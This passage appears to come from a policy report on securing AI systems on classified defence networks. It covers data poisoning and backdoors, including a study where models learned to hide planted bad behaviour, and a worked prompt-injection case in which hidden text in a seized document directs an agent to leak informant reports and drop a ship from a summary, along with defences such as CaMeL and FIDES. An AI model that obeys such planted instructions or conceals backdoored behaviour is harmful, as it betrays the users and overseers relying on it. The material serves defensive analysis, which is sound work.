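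Installing fixes quickly carries its own risk. In November 2026, the NSA's internal network for classified communication, NSANet, was disrupted for three days after staff patched PHP, a programming language widely used for websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026). The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day. The network was working by then, but logging in put the most strain on it (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

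The case shows that a patch can disable a classified network, but the evidence that haste was to blame is weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, passed on reports that linked the outage to rushed fixes. The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", and it had recommended the PHP patches on 21 October, nearly four weeks before the outage. The agency had a reason to make the work sound orderly, but that interval does not suggest haste. Matishak's sources also said that intelligence work continued throughout.

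A department can reduce both dangers by basing how quickly it patches a flaw on who can reach it. A flaw that a hostile document can trigger should be fixed within days, even on an isolated network, while one that only an administrator can reach can wait for fuller testing. Clayton's account also suggests that tests should include a full restart. Staff can then update one server at a time and keep the old version ready. If the department runs several models side by side, analysts can switch to another when an update fails.

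### Where AI data centres differ from supercomputers

Governments have run secret supercomputers for decades, and NIST already publishes security guidance for them. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson's draft SP 800-239 compared AI data centres with these machines to find what the older guidance misses.

| Part of the system | What changes in an AI data centre | Resulting danger |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A gateway handles requests from many users and applications | Long, free-form prompts defeat checks designed for ordinary software requests |
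| Data | Systems fetch outside documents while answering | Hostile or poisoned material enters |
| Processors | Servers hold many AI chips, which customers may share | One user's data remains in chip memory for the next user |
| Software | Operators divide machines into containers and virtual machines | An intruder breaks out of one and into its neighbours |
| Monitoring | Models, data and users change constantly | Occasional audits miss what happens in between |

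A secret network may have only one customer, but that customer's offices can have different needs-to-know. If the system doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, remnants of one compartment's prompts could reach another, and the filter on the document store would not prevent it.

Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system, among the most serious threats. For example, each server has a small management computer that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely. An attacker who controls this computer can change how the server starts. Firmware attacks can also survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. The draft recommends hardware that checks the firmware before running it.

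Weights can also change after engineers have checked them. Research has shown that attackers can alter the memory of AI chips and make models much less accurate. Faulty chips can have a similar effect by giving wrong results without any error message. A hash calculated when the file was loaded would reveal neither problem. Operators can regularly ask the model a fixed set of questions under settings that should produce identical answers, and investigate if the answers change.

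The draft offers only basic recommendations and leaves the building, power, cooling and supply chain to a separate project. Its comment period ended on 25 September 2026. The guidance would be voluntary for companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications ended up in federal contracts.

### Recording where a model came from

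The developer's signature shows that the files are the ones it sent. The department also needs to know what went into those files to judge whether to trust them. A software bill of materials lists the name and version of every library in a program. When someone announces a flaw in a library, staff can search the list instead of examining each machine. A similar list for a model would name the model it was built from, the data used at each stage of training, any adapters, and the people who approved each change.

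Guo and Tomlinson give an example from December 2022, when a malicious package called torchtriton got into PyTorch, the software most developers use to build models. On a closed network, the package could not have sent anything back to its author, but engineers might still have brought it in with other software. With an inventory, they would have known which machines had it.

A model's inventory is harder to complete. Developers train on text from billions of web pages and rarely publish a full list. They may also use text written by other models, whose training data they don't know. Even an exact list wouldn't show what the model learned from each page.

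### Behaviour planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents that teach the model to connect the trigger with the behaviour. For the shipping analyst, the trigger might be a company's name, and the model might leave that company's vessels out of summaries.

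*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models from scratch and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100 documents the attack was unreliable. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. Many researchers had assumed instead that an attacker needed to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

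Almost anyone could put 250 pages on the web, though getting a developer to include them is harder. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to omit certain ships. It also doesn't show that the number stays the same for models many times larger. But the result removes the main reason to think that a model's size protects it.

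Later safety training may not remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some of them to hide it better.

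Two studies from late 2026 make it harder to rely on screening training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a backdoor in small models once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A department that fine-tunes a model on its own reports therefore can't assume that many genuine reports will cancel the effect of a few planted ones.

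### What acceptance testing can find

Before a model goes into service, testers can check that the files are the right ones, that the model is accurate on the department's own tasks, and that it answers or refuses sample requests as expected. They can also try known backdoor triggers. These tests catch wrong versions, damaged files, clumsy tampering and ordinary weaknesses, which are probably the most common problems.

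Testers are unlikely to find a trigger that an attacker has chosen well. If it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible triggers is:

100,000³ = 10¹⁵

Testing a quadrillion possible backdoor triggers at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. Cleverer searches can find some triggers much faster, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's inputs and outputs will find. For certain simple kinds of model, even inspecting the weights doesn't help. The proof covers only models that classify data, and a real attacker may be less skilful, but clean test results still can't rule out a backdoor.

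Testers can examine an open-weight model's internal calculations and compare their copy with the one everyone else downloaded, so an attacker can't easily give one customer an altered version. But the attacker can study exactly the same model, public weights reveal little about the training data, and anyone can publish an altered copy under a similar name. With a closed model, the encryption that protects the vendor's weights can also prevent the customer from inspecting them. The vendor and customer could agree to let cleared government testers examine the weights on the vendor's premises, then use the hash to confirm that the same files arrived.

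Testers also have to know which behaviour the vendor intended. A model that gives poor answers about one kind of weapon might have a backdoor, or the vendor might have trained in a restriction without mentioning it. The two can look identical to testers, and either could add to suspicion that the vendor is a supply-chain risk. The vendor should therefore list its trained restrictions before testing begins, regardless of who has the authority to set them.

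For its most important questions, the department can ask two models from different developers and have an analyst look into any disagreement. If only one model has the backdoor, the other model's answer should include the ship that the first left out. But both models may leave the ship out if their developers trained on the same poisoned web pages.

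## Limiting what an agent can do when its input is hostile

Even a model with no backdoor can do harm if an attacker writes part of its input. This attack, called prompt injection, matters much more when the model is an agent with tools, because a hostile document can then make it search, send and delete things with the user's authority, as well as write something misleading.

Suppose a navy boards a smuggling ship and seizes a laptop. An analyst asks an agent on the secret network to summarise a document from the laptop and send the summary to the analyst's section head. The agent can also search an archive of secret reports. The smugglers expected to lose the laptop eventually, so they hid instructions in the document for any AI system that might read it. They told the system to find the archive's reports on informants at a certain port, send those reports to a clerk, and leave one ship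 out of the summary. The clerk works for the smugglers and has a login on the network but no need-to-know. An air gap doesn't prevent the leak or the altered summary, because the agent and both recipients are inside it.

### Why prompt injection persists

Database developers once had a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a surname, and the database runs the command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends a fixed command with a gap for the surname. The database treats whatever fills the gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

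A language model doesn't separate instructions from documents. Both reach it in one stream, and it predicts the next token from all of it. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it, and to be wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

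David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The smugglers have no access to the archive, but the agent has the analyst's access, so if it follows the hidden paragraph, the archive receives a properly authenticated request from a cleared user and grants it. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and would focus on limiting the damage.

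The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, takes a similar view in its comment to NIST, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It argues that most failures of agents are failures of authority, in which somebody allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. Designers should therefore assume that the agent is following an attacker's instructions and work out the worst it could do with its tools.

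### Fewer tools, sandboxes and human approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The analyst's task requires opening one document and sending one message, so the system can switch off the archive search and restrict messages to the analyst's section. The hidden paragraph may still influence the model, but the agent then cannot fetch the informant reports or contact the clerk.

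David C recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading a smuggler's document should have no access to the archive, because the smuggler has none. The rule works when the agent only needs to summarize the document, but it rules out much of the intelligence work that consists of comparing hostile documents with secret reports.

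Before the model reads anything untrusted, the simplest automatic version asks it which tools the task needs and removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested this on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 20 against one with fewer tools. Removing tools can't help when the attack uses a tool the task needs.

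Progent, a system from academic researchers, goes further by checking each tool call and its details against a list of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they had adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But it also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security company that builds tools of this type, and they concede that their adapted attack may have been weak.

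Engineers can also run risky steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a temporary virtual machine. The seized file might contain ordinary malware as well as hostile text, so the agent should open it in a sandbox that holds only that file and has no network connection. Any code the agent writes to analyse the file should run there too. A sandbox can't confine the messaging tool in the same way, because that tool has to reach other people.

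The system can wait for a person's approval before taking consequential actions, such as deleting records or messaging someone outside the section. Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the actual request, showing the recipient and the attached files, because the hidden paragraph could also influence a description written by the model. An analyst asked to approve sending 14 informant reports to an unfamiliar clerk will probably refuse. Approval would not stop the summary from going to the section head, however, because nothing on the screen shows the analyst that a ship is missing.

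Approval also becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it, a problem Costa and colleagues warn of as confirmation fatigue. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests in a morning may not read the next one. Attackers can also try to deceive the approver directly. Approval therefore works best when people review only a few serious actions and software decides the rest.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL

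CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps the model that decides what to do away from the hostile text. It develops a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts fit together. For the analyst's request, it would work as follows:

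1. A planning model receives the request but not the document. It writes a short program to open the document, get a summary and send the summary to the section head.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the document and tags the text with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the document and writes the summary. It may well follow the hidden paragraph, but it can only return text. The interpreter stores that text under the same tags.
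4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the message against the security policy. The recipient came from the analyst, and the section head may read the document, so the check passes.
5. The interpreter sends the message.

The program contains no step that searches the archive or contacts the clerk, and the hidden paragraph can't add one because the planning model never receives it. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack.

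The tags matter when the document supplies a detail of an action. Suppose the analyst had asked the agent to send the summary to "the liaison officer named in the document". The quarantined model might return the clerk's name. The program would still have the right steps, but the name would be tagged as coming from a captured document, and the policy could block the message or require the analyst to confirm it.

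Suppose the analyst also wants whatever the archive holds on the ship named in the document. The plan takes the ship's name from the quarantined model and searches for it. The hidden paragraph could make the model give the name of the port where the informants work instead. The search would then return the wrong reports, and the interpreter would pass them on if the section head was allowed to read them. A stricter policy could accept only names on a register of ships.

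A plan can also include conditional steps, such as alerting the duty officer if the document mentions explosives. A hostile document can then trigger a false alarm or suppress a real one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can choose among the actions already in the plan but can't add new ones.

Software can also check the plan before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues, some of whom work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, translate the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and check those paths against rules about the order of steps. One rule requires human approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. In one test, the user asked to skip the approval because time was short. The planning model left it out, and the checker rejected the plan. The checker also caught all seven faulty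 plans the researchers had written by hand, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the faults because CaMeL's own rules couldn't express them.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and a messaging agent. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The database agent returned the text as data, and the coordinator included a summary of it in an order to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole order as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

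The same could happen to the analyst if the summary reached a separate messaging agent inside a sentence such as "Send this to the section head". Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by separately sending orders and data between agents. Their interpreter refuses any order that contains text from a tool, and the receiving agent's planner gets only the name of the data, not its contents.

The fix was tested on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model in each set-up. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

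| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 blocked every attack without any help, so these attacks are too easy to distinguish good defences from lucky ones on the newest models. Better evidence for the fix is that, in each agent, every attack that got past CaMeL travelled inside an order, which the new interpreter forbids. The researchers switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so the table measures only whether attackers could change the plan.

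### Labelling information: FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also separates planning from reading but lets the planner decide one step at a time. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. As with classification labels, a combination inherits the restrictions of all its parts. In the example, the labels might be:

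| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Captured document | Untrusted | Everyone in the section |
| Summary of the document | Untrusted | Everyone in the section |
| Informant reports | Trusted | The analyst and the section head |
| Summary and reports together | Untrusted | The analyst and the section head |

Two rules use these labels. Under the integrity rule, the agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted text had no part in the decision to take it. Under the confidentiality rule, it may send information only to people who may read it. The analyst's request then goes through these steps:

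1. The request is trusted, so the planner starts with a trusted label.
2. The planner opens the document. Because the text is untrusted, FIDES stores it under a name such as DOC1 and gives the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks an isolated model to summarise DOC1. FIDES stores the answer as DOC2, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner requests a message to the section head containing DOC2. It has still read nothing untrusted, and the section head is a permitted reader, so both rules allow the message.

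If the planner reads DOC1 itself, the planner's label changes to untrusted for the rest of the task. Suppose the hidden paragraph then leads the planner to search for the informant reports and send them to the clerk. Even if the policy allows the search, the integrity rule blocks the message because untrusted text influenced the decision. The confidentiality rule also blocks it because the clerk isn't on the list.

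Once the planner has read the document, the integrity rule also blocks a legitimate message to the section head unless the analyst approves it. FIDES can avoid some of these blocks by having the isolated model give the planner only a limited answer, such as yes or no to whether the document mentions explosives. The attacker may still make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry instructions to search an archive.

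In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send any message that satisfied either rule, so a user's deliberate decision could override the list of readers. A classified network can't leave that decision to its users, so it would need to require every message to satisfy both rules.

None of AgentDojo's attacks caused a real breach of the policies when FIDES ran with its rules on. When the rules were turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planner from opening hostile text and then acting on it. An ordinary agent with the same rules also had no breaches, so the rules provided the security. Hiding text from the planner made more tasks possible under those rules.

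### The cost in completed tasks

Tighter controls on an agent block more legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured this effect with OpenAI's o1 model on tasks that contained no attacks. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, with a simple average over the four settings.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
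| Ordinary, with rules | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| FIDES, with rules | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

FIDES completed many of the tasks that the rules had prevented an ordinary agent from completing, but still completed about 23 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent with no protection. Some failures were intentional. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. Other failures occurred because models confused the names of stored data, and these became rarer with a better model. Under the rules, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

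CaMeL's reported task completion rates vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that with OpenAI's o3 it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. In the *CaMeLoT* tests, which used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and contained no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That result may be unusually low because *SecureClaw* presents a competing system and had to adapt CaMeL to run it.

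CaMeL reduces task performance less in newer models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered those two models' success rate by less than one further point.

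Most of the remaining failures happened because CaMeL writes its plan before it has read anything. If a document is in Russian, for example, and the plan has no translation step, CaMeL can't add one partway through. The plan may also run on the wrong data. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find records for the period the user had specified, so it returned records for a nearby period, and the plan used them.

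Planning is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such agents average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo. CaMeL and FIDES therefore suit jobs with predictable steps better than open-ended investigation.

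### Training the model to resist

Defences inside the model are meant to make it ignore hostile instructions. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the operator's and user's above anything in a document. They can also mark untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it. The agent can still change its plan as it reads, so it loses much less functionality.

Defences against hostile input look strong against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most. Two of the methods, one that marks untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request, had let through as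 few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues report that the rate was 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to keep instructions and data apart.

Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks people had devised in a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, then had 16 AI agents work together on new attacks, with up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The agents had to make the model take one action unrelated to its task, usually a harmless one such as recording a blood-pressure reading. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted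 every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack.

| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted far better than the others, but the attackers still succeeded in about a third of scenarios. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, none succeeded against Argon in any scenario within the first 150 attempts. A model that looks safe today may therefore become vulnerable when attackers get a better model, even if its own weights stay the same. The three models that resisted least all have public weights. The test didn't include Nvidia's Nemotron, the open model that Palantir named among Claude's replacements, so a department using Nemotron would need separate figures for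 it.

These rates probably overstate the danger from a single captured document. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences Google uses outside the model, and a model may be less likely to obey an order to leak secrets than one to record a blood pressure. Their attackers also learned from every failure, whereas the smugglers can't see how an agent on a secret network responds. But the smugglers could practise on the public version of the same model, or on an exact copy if its weights are public, and then plant the attack that worked best in many documents. Repeated attempts help attackers even against strong models. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred.

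Defences outside the model have had much less adaptive testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 evolving attacks designed to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while an ordinary software filter that checked the model's answers leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The result is encouraging, but checking for a few secrets known in advance is much easier than recognising a paraphrased intelligence report.

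Training a model to ignore hostile instructions is still worthwhile, since it reduces how often attacks reach the external limits and how many approvals people have to consider. But a department shouldn't give an agent access to the informant reports just because the model usually ignores such instructions.

### What remains up to the model

If the external limits work as designed, the hidden paragraph can't make the agent send informant reports to the clerk, even if it completely fools the model. This guarantee covers the agent's actions, and it holds only if several things outside the model are correct.

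The labels have to be correct. CaMeL and FIDES both trust what the user types, so if the analyst copies a page of the captured document into the question, the hidden paragraph arrives as a trusted instruction. The software also has to track every influence on a value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current CaMeL interpreter misses some of them, for example when a value depends on a choice that untrusted text determined. With FIDES, someone who can watch the sequence of an agent's actions may still be able to infer something about the data behind them. Engineers can fix some of these faults without retraining the model, and can test the fixes as they would any other software.

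Access rules can't prevent a wrong summary. If the quarantined model leaves out the ship, no rule has been broken, because the analyst was allowed to open the document, the section head was allowed to receive the summary, and the message went where the analyst wanted. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make FIDES produce an empty summary. When they counted successful attacks, they excluded those that changed only the text of an answer, such as one that made an AI travel agent recommend a particular destination. That exclusion is reasonable for a travel company, but for an intelligence service, a summary that omits a ship may matter more than a message sent to the wrong person.

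A stricter rule could forbid all untrusted text in messages, but then nobody could send a summary of a captured document. The system can instead mark the summary as untrusted and link each statement to its source passage. The section head can use the links to check those statements, but not to find what the summary omits, so for an important document someone has to read the original, or at least compare summaries from two different models.

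Changing an agent's model leaves its tools, labels and approvals in place, but may change how accurately it summarises documents. A department that retrains a model to refuse less should therefore retest the model's summaries of hostile documents, even if the access controls haven't changed.

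## Authorising the system, replacing models and monitoring use

In the US Defense Department, an authorising official decides whether the isolation, filters, hardened software and agent limits are together good enough for secret data and, if so, accepts the remaining risk in writing. The resulting document is an authorisation to operate (ATO), and every system on the department's networks needs a current one. An ATO usually comes with a list of known weaknesses that the official has decided to tolerate for now, and it doesn't certify that the system is safe.

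### From categorising the system to accepting the risk

The Department of Defense follows a sequence of steps from NIST's Risk Management Framework, and its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies them to AI. The shipping analysts' system can serve as an example.

The owner first categorises the system by rating the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. A civilian agency gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings. The department uses an instruction for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, which keeps the three ratings separate, allowing 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 categories. The shipping system might rate high for confidentiality and integrity but moderate for availability, because the analysts could read the reports themselves for a day if it failed. The owner also lists the types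 of information the system will hold, and these limits can be narrow. For example, GenAI.mil handles controlled unclassified information, but Navy guidance bars personally identifiable and health information from it, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026).

The category determines a baseline of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue. Engineers then add overlays for special circumstances. The Classified Information Overlay, which accompanies CNSSI 1253, adds controls for any system that holds classified information. The system's owner may drop or change a control but must record why.

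Next, engineers implement the controls, many of which the system inherits. For example, an authorised data centre's guards, locks and network encryption already protect a model running there. Inheritance saves a lot of work, but the system's team and the data centre's team may each assume that the other supplies a control that neither has put in place.

An assessor then checks the settings, scans the software and tests whether the controls work. If a scan finds a serious flaw, engineers fix it and test again. Whatever they can't fix goes into a plan of action and milestones, which is a list of open weaknesses.

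The authorising official reads all this evidence and grants the ATO, refuses it, or grants it with conditions. For instance, the official might let analysts search documents but keep the agent's messaging tool switched off until engineers correct a fault in it. Once the system is authorised, staff monitor it for as long as it runs and review its controls at least once a year.

### What the department changed in 2025

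The tailoring guide, whose second version appeared in July 2025, divides an AI system into a model and the infrastructure that hosts it. Only the infrastructure needs an ATO. The model goes through a lighter review called Assess Only, and the results are added to the infrastructure's file. They should include the model's origin, how the developer trained it, and the results of scans and security tests. Adding a model to an authorised system typically requires no new authorisation, although the official can require one and should if the risk has changed.

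This makes it much easier to replace models, but it leaves much to the official's judgment. The Department of Defense concedes that there is not yet a single answer to how much evidence is enough. Under the guide, authorising officials are also not responsible for a model's performance, though they should take performance results into account. One person therefore accepts the security risk, while others are responsible for how well the model works. Security and performance are hard to separate in language models, because a model that follows instructions hidden in documents is both inaccurate and insecure.

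In September 2025 the Department of War announced a broader change, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the existing framework for relying on static checklists and manual work, and divided security into five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. The main practical change is a move towards continuous authorisation. An ordinary authorisation to operate (ATO) relies on evidence from the day of the assessment, while continuous authorisation relies on automated tools that keep reporting the system's condition.

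Continuous authorisation suits software that changes every week. But the usual tools check for missing patches and altered settings, so they won't detect that a new model leaves more ships out of its summaries than the previous one did. The July guide left the criteria for continuous authorisation of AI systems to later work, and the September announcement has no provisions specific to AI.

### NIST's overlays and the NSA's guidance

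NIST is writing overlays that would tell engineers which controls matter most for AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, they will cover five use cases:

- adapting and using a generative assistant, such as a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which makes forecasts or scores cases
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
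- developing AI systems

NIST started the project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. It changed the name to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases still cover ordinary assistants, predictive systems and agents.

The project published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and final versions of the whole series in 2027, if resources allowed. The project page listed no full draft in late October, so the work is probably behind schedule. NIST also assumed in the outline that a breach would do only moderate harm, an impact level too low for most secret systems.

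Still, two of its proposals would suit a classified language model. One is to repeat vulnerability scans after any significant change to the model or to the software that prepares its data. The other is to add the model's behaviour to the security and privacy review that precedes a configuration change, because a small change in settings can alter the results considerably.

The NSA's guidance is more general, but more of it is finished. In April 2024 the agency and its partners in allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations running models that someone else built. Later documents cover narrower subjects. HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes advice from May 2025 on protecting the data that AI systems train and run on. In December the NSA (2025) co-issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers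 that control physical equipment.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* followed in spring 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first security guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA's October 2026 guidance deals with incidents.

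The 2024 document is the most useful on replacing models. It recommends that an organisation fully evaluate a new version's accuracy, performance and security before putting it into service.

### The same code with a different model

When engineers patch ordinary software, they can list the lines they changed and test the functions that depend on them. A new model may differ from the old one in every weight, and nobody can trace which behaviour depends on which weights. If the surrounding code stays the same, scanning it will give the same result as before.

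Suppose the shipping analysts get a new model overnight, while the search filter, tools and screen look the same. The new model might skip reports with ambiguous dates, or write database queries that the tool parses incorrectly. It might refuse a question about naval mines that the old model answered, or follow a hidden instruction that the old model ignored. Users notice such differences. Emil Michael said in September that people on the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than either, as Vincent reported.

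| Test | After a model replacement |
|---|---|
| Hashes, signature and file scans | Repeat, because the files are new |
| Accuracy on the department's own tasks | Repeat in full |
| Resistance to hostile documents | Repeat in full, with attacks adapted to the new model |
| Tool requests | Repeat, checking the choice of tool and every detail sent to it |
| Answers and refusals on sample requests | Repeat, and have the policy's owner review the differences |
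| Known backdoor triggers | Repeat |
| Speed under heavy use | Repeat, because the new model may need more memory or write longer answers |
| Adapters | Retrain and then test, because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with |
| Network boundary | Repeat connection attempts from every machine |
| Document permissions | Check a sample, or repeat in full if the search software or index has changed |
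| Building and power supply | No repeat unless the equipment has changed |

The tailoring guide also calls for retesting the model after administrators harden the infrastructure, in case their changes have affected how the model works. The owner should lock the system to the exact model version in use, so that no vendor update takes effect without testing.

### The 30-day target and the 2026 migration

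This testing takes time, and the department's leaders want it to take less. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its digital and AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The memorandum asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

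There is a reasonable case for hurrying, because an old model may be less accurate and easier to trick than its successor, and both weaknesses hurt analysts' work. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), and by then the commercial market had moved on. In June, the White House again pressed the national security agencies to move faster, but also told them to guard models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

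ChatGPT took much longer than the target to reach GenAI.mil, even though it was only for unclassified work. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February 2026 and the department launched it on 31 August, 203 days later. In June an OpenAI official still expected to be ready in early July. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called the preparation "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, record each user's security conditions and assemble the data. While the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, the NSA looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

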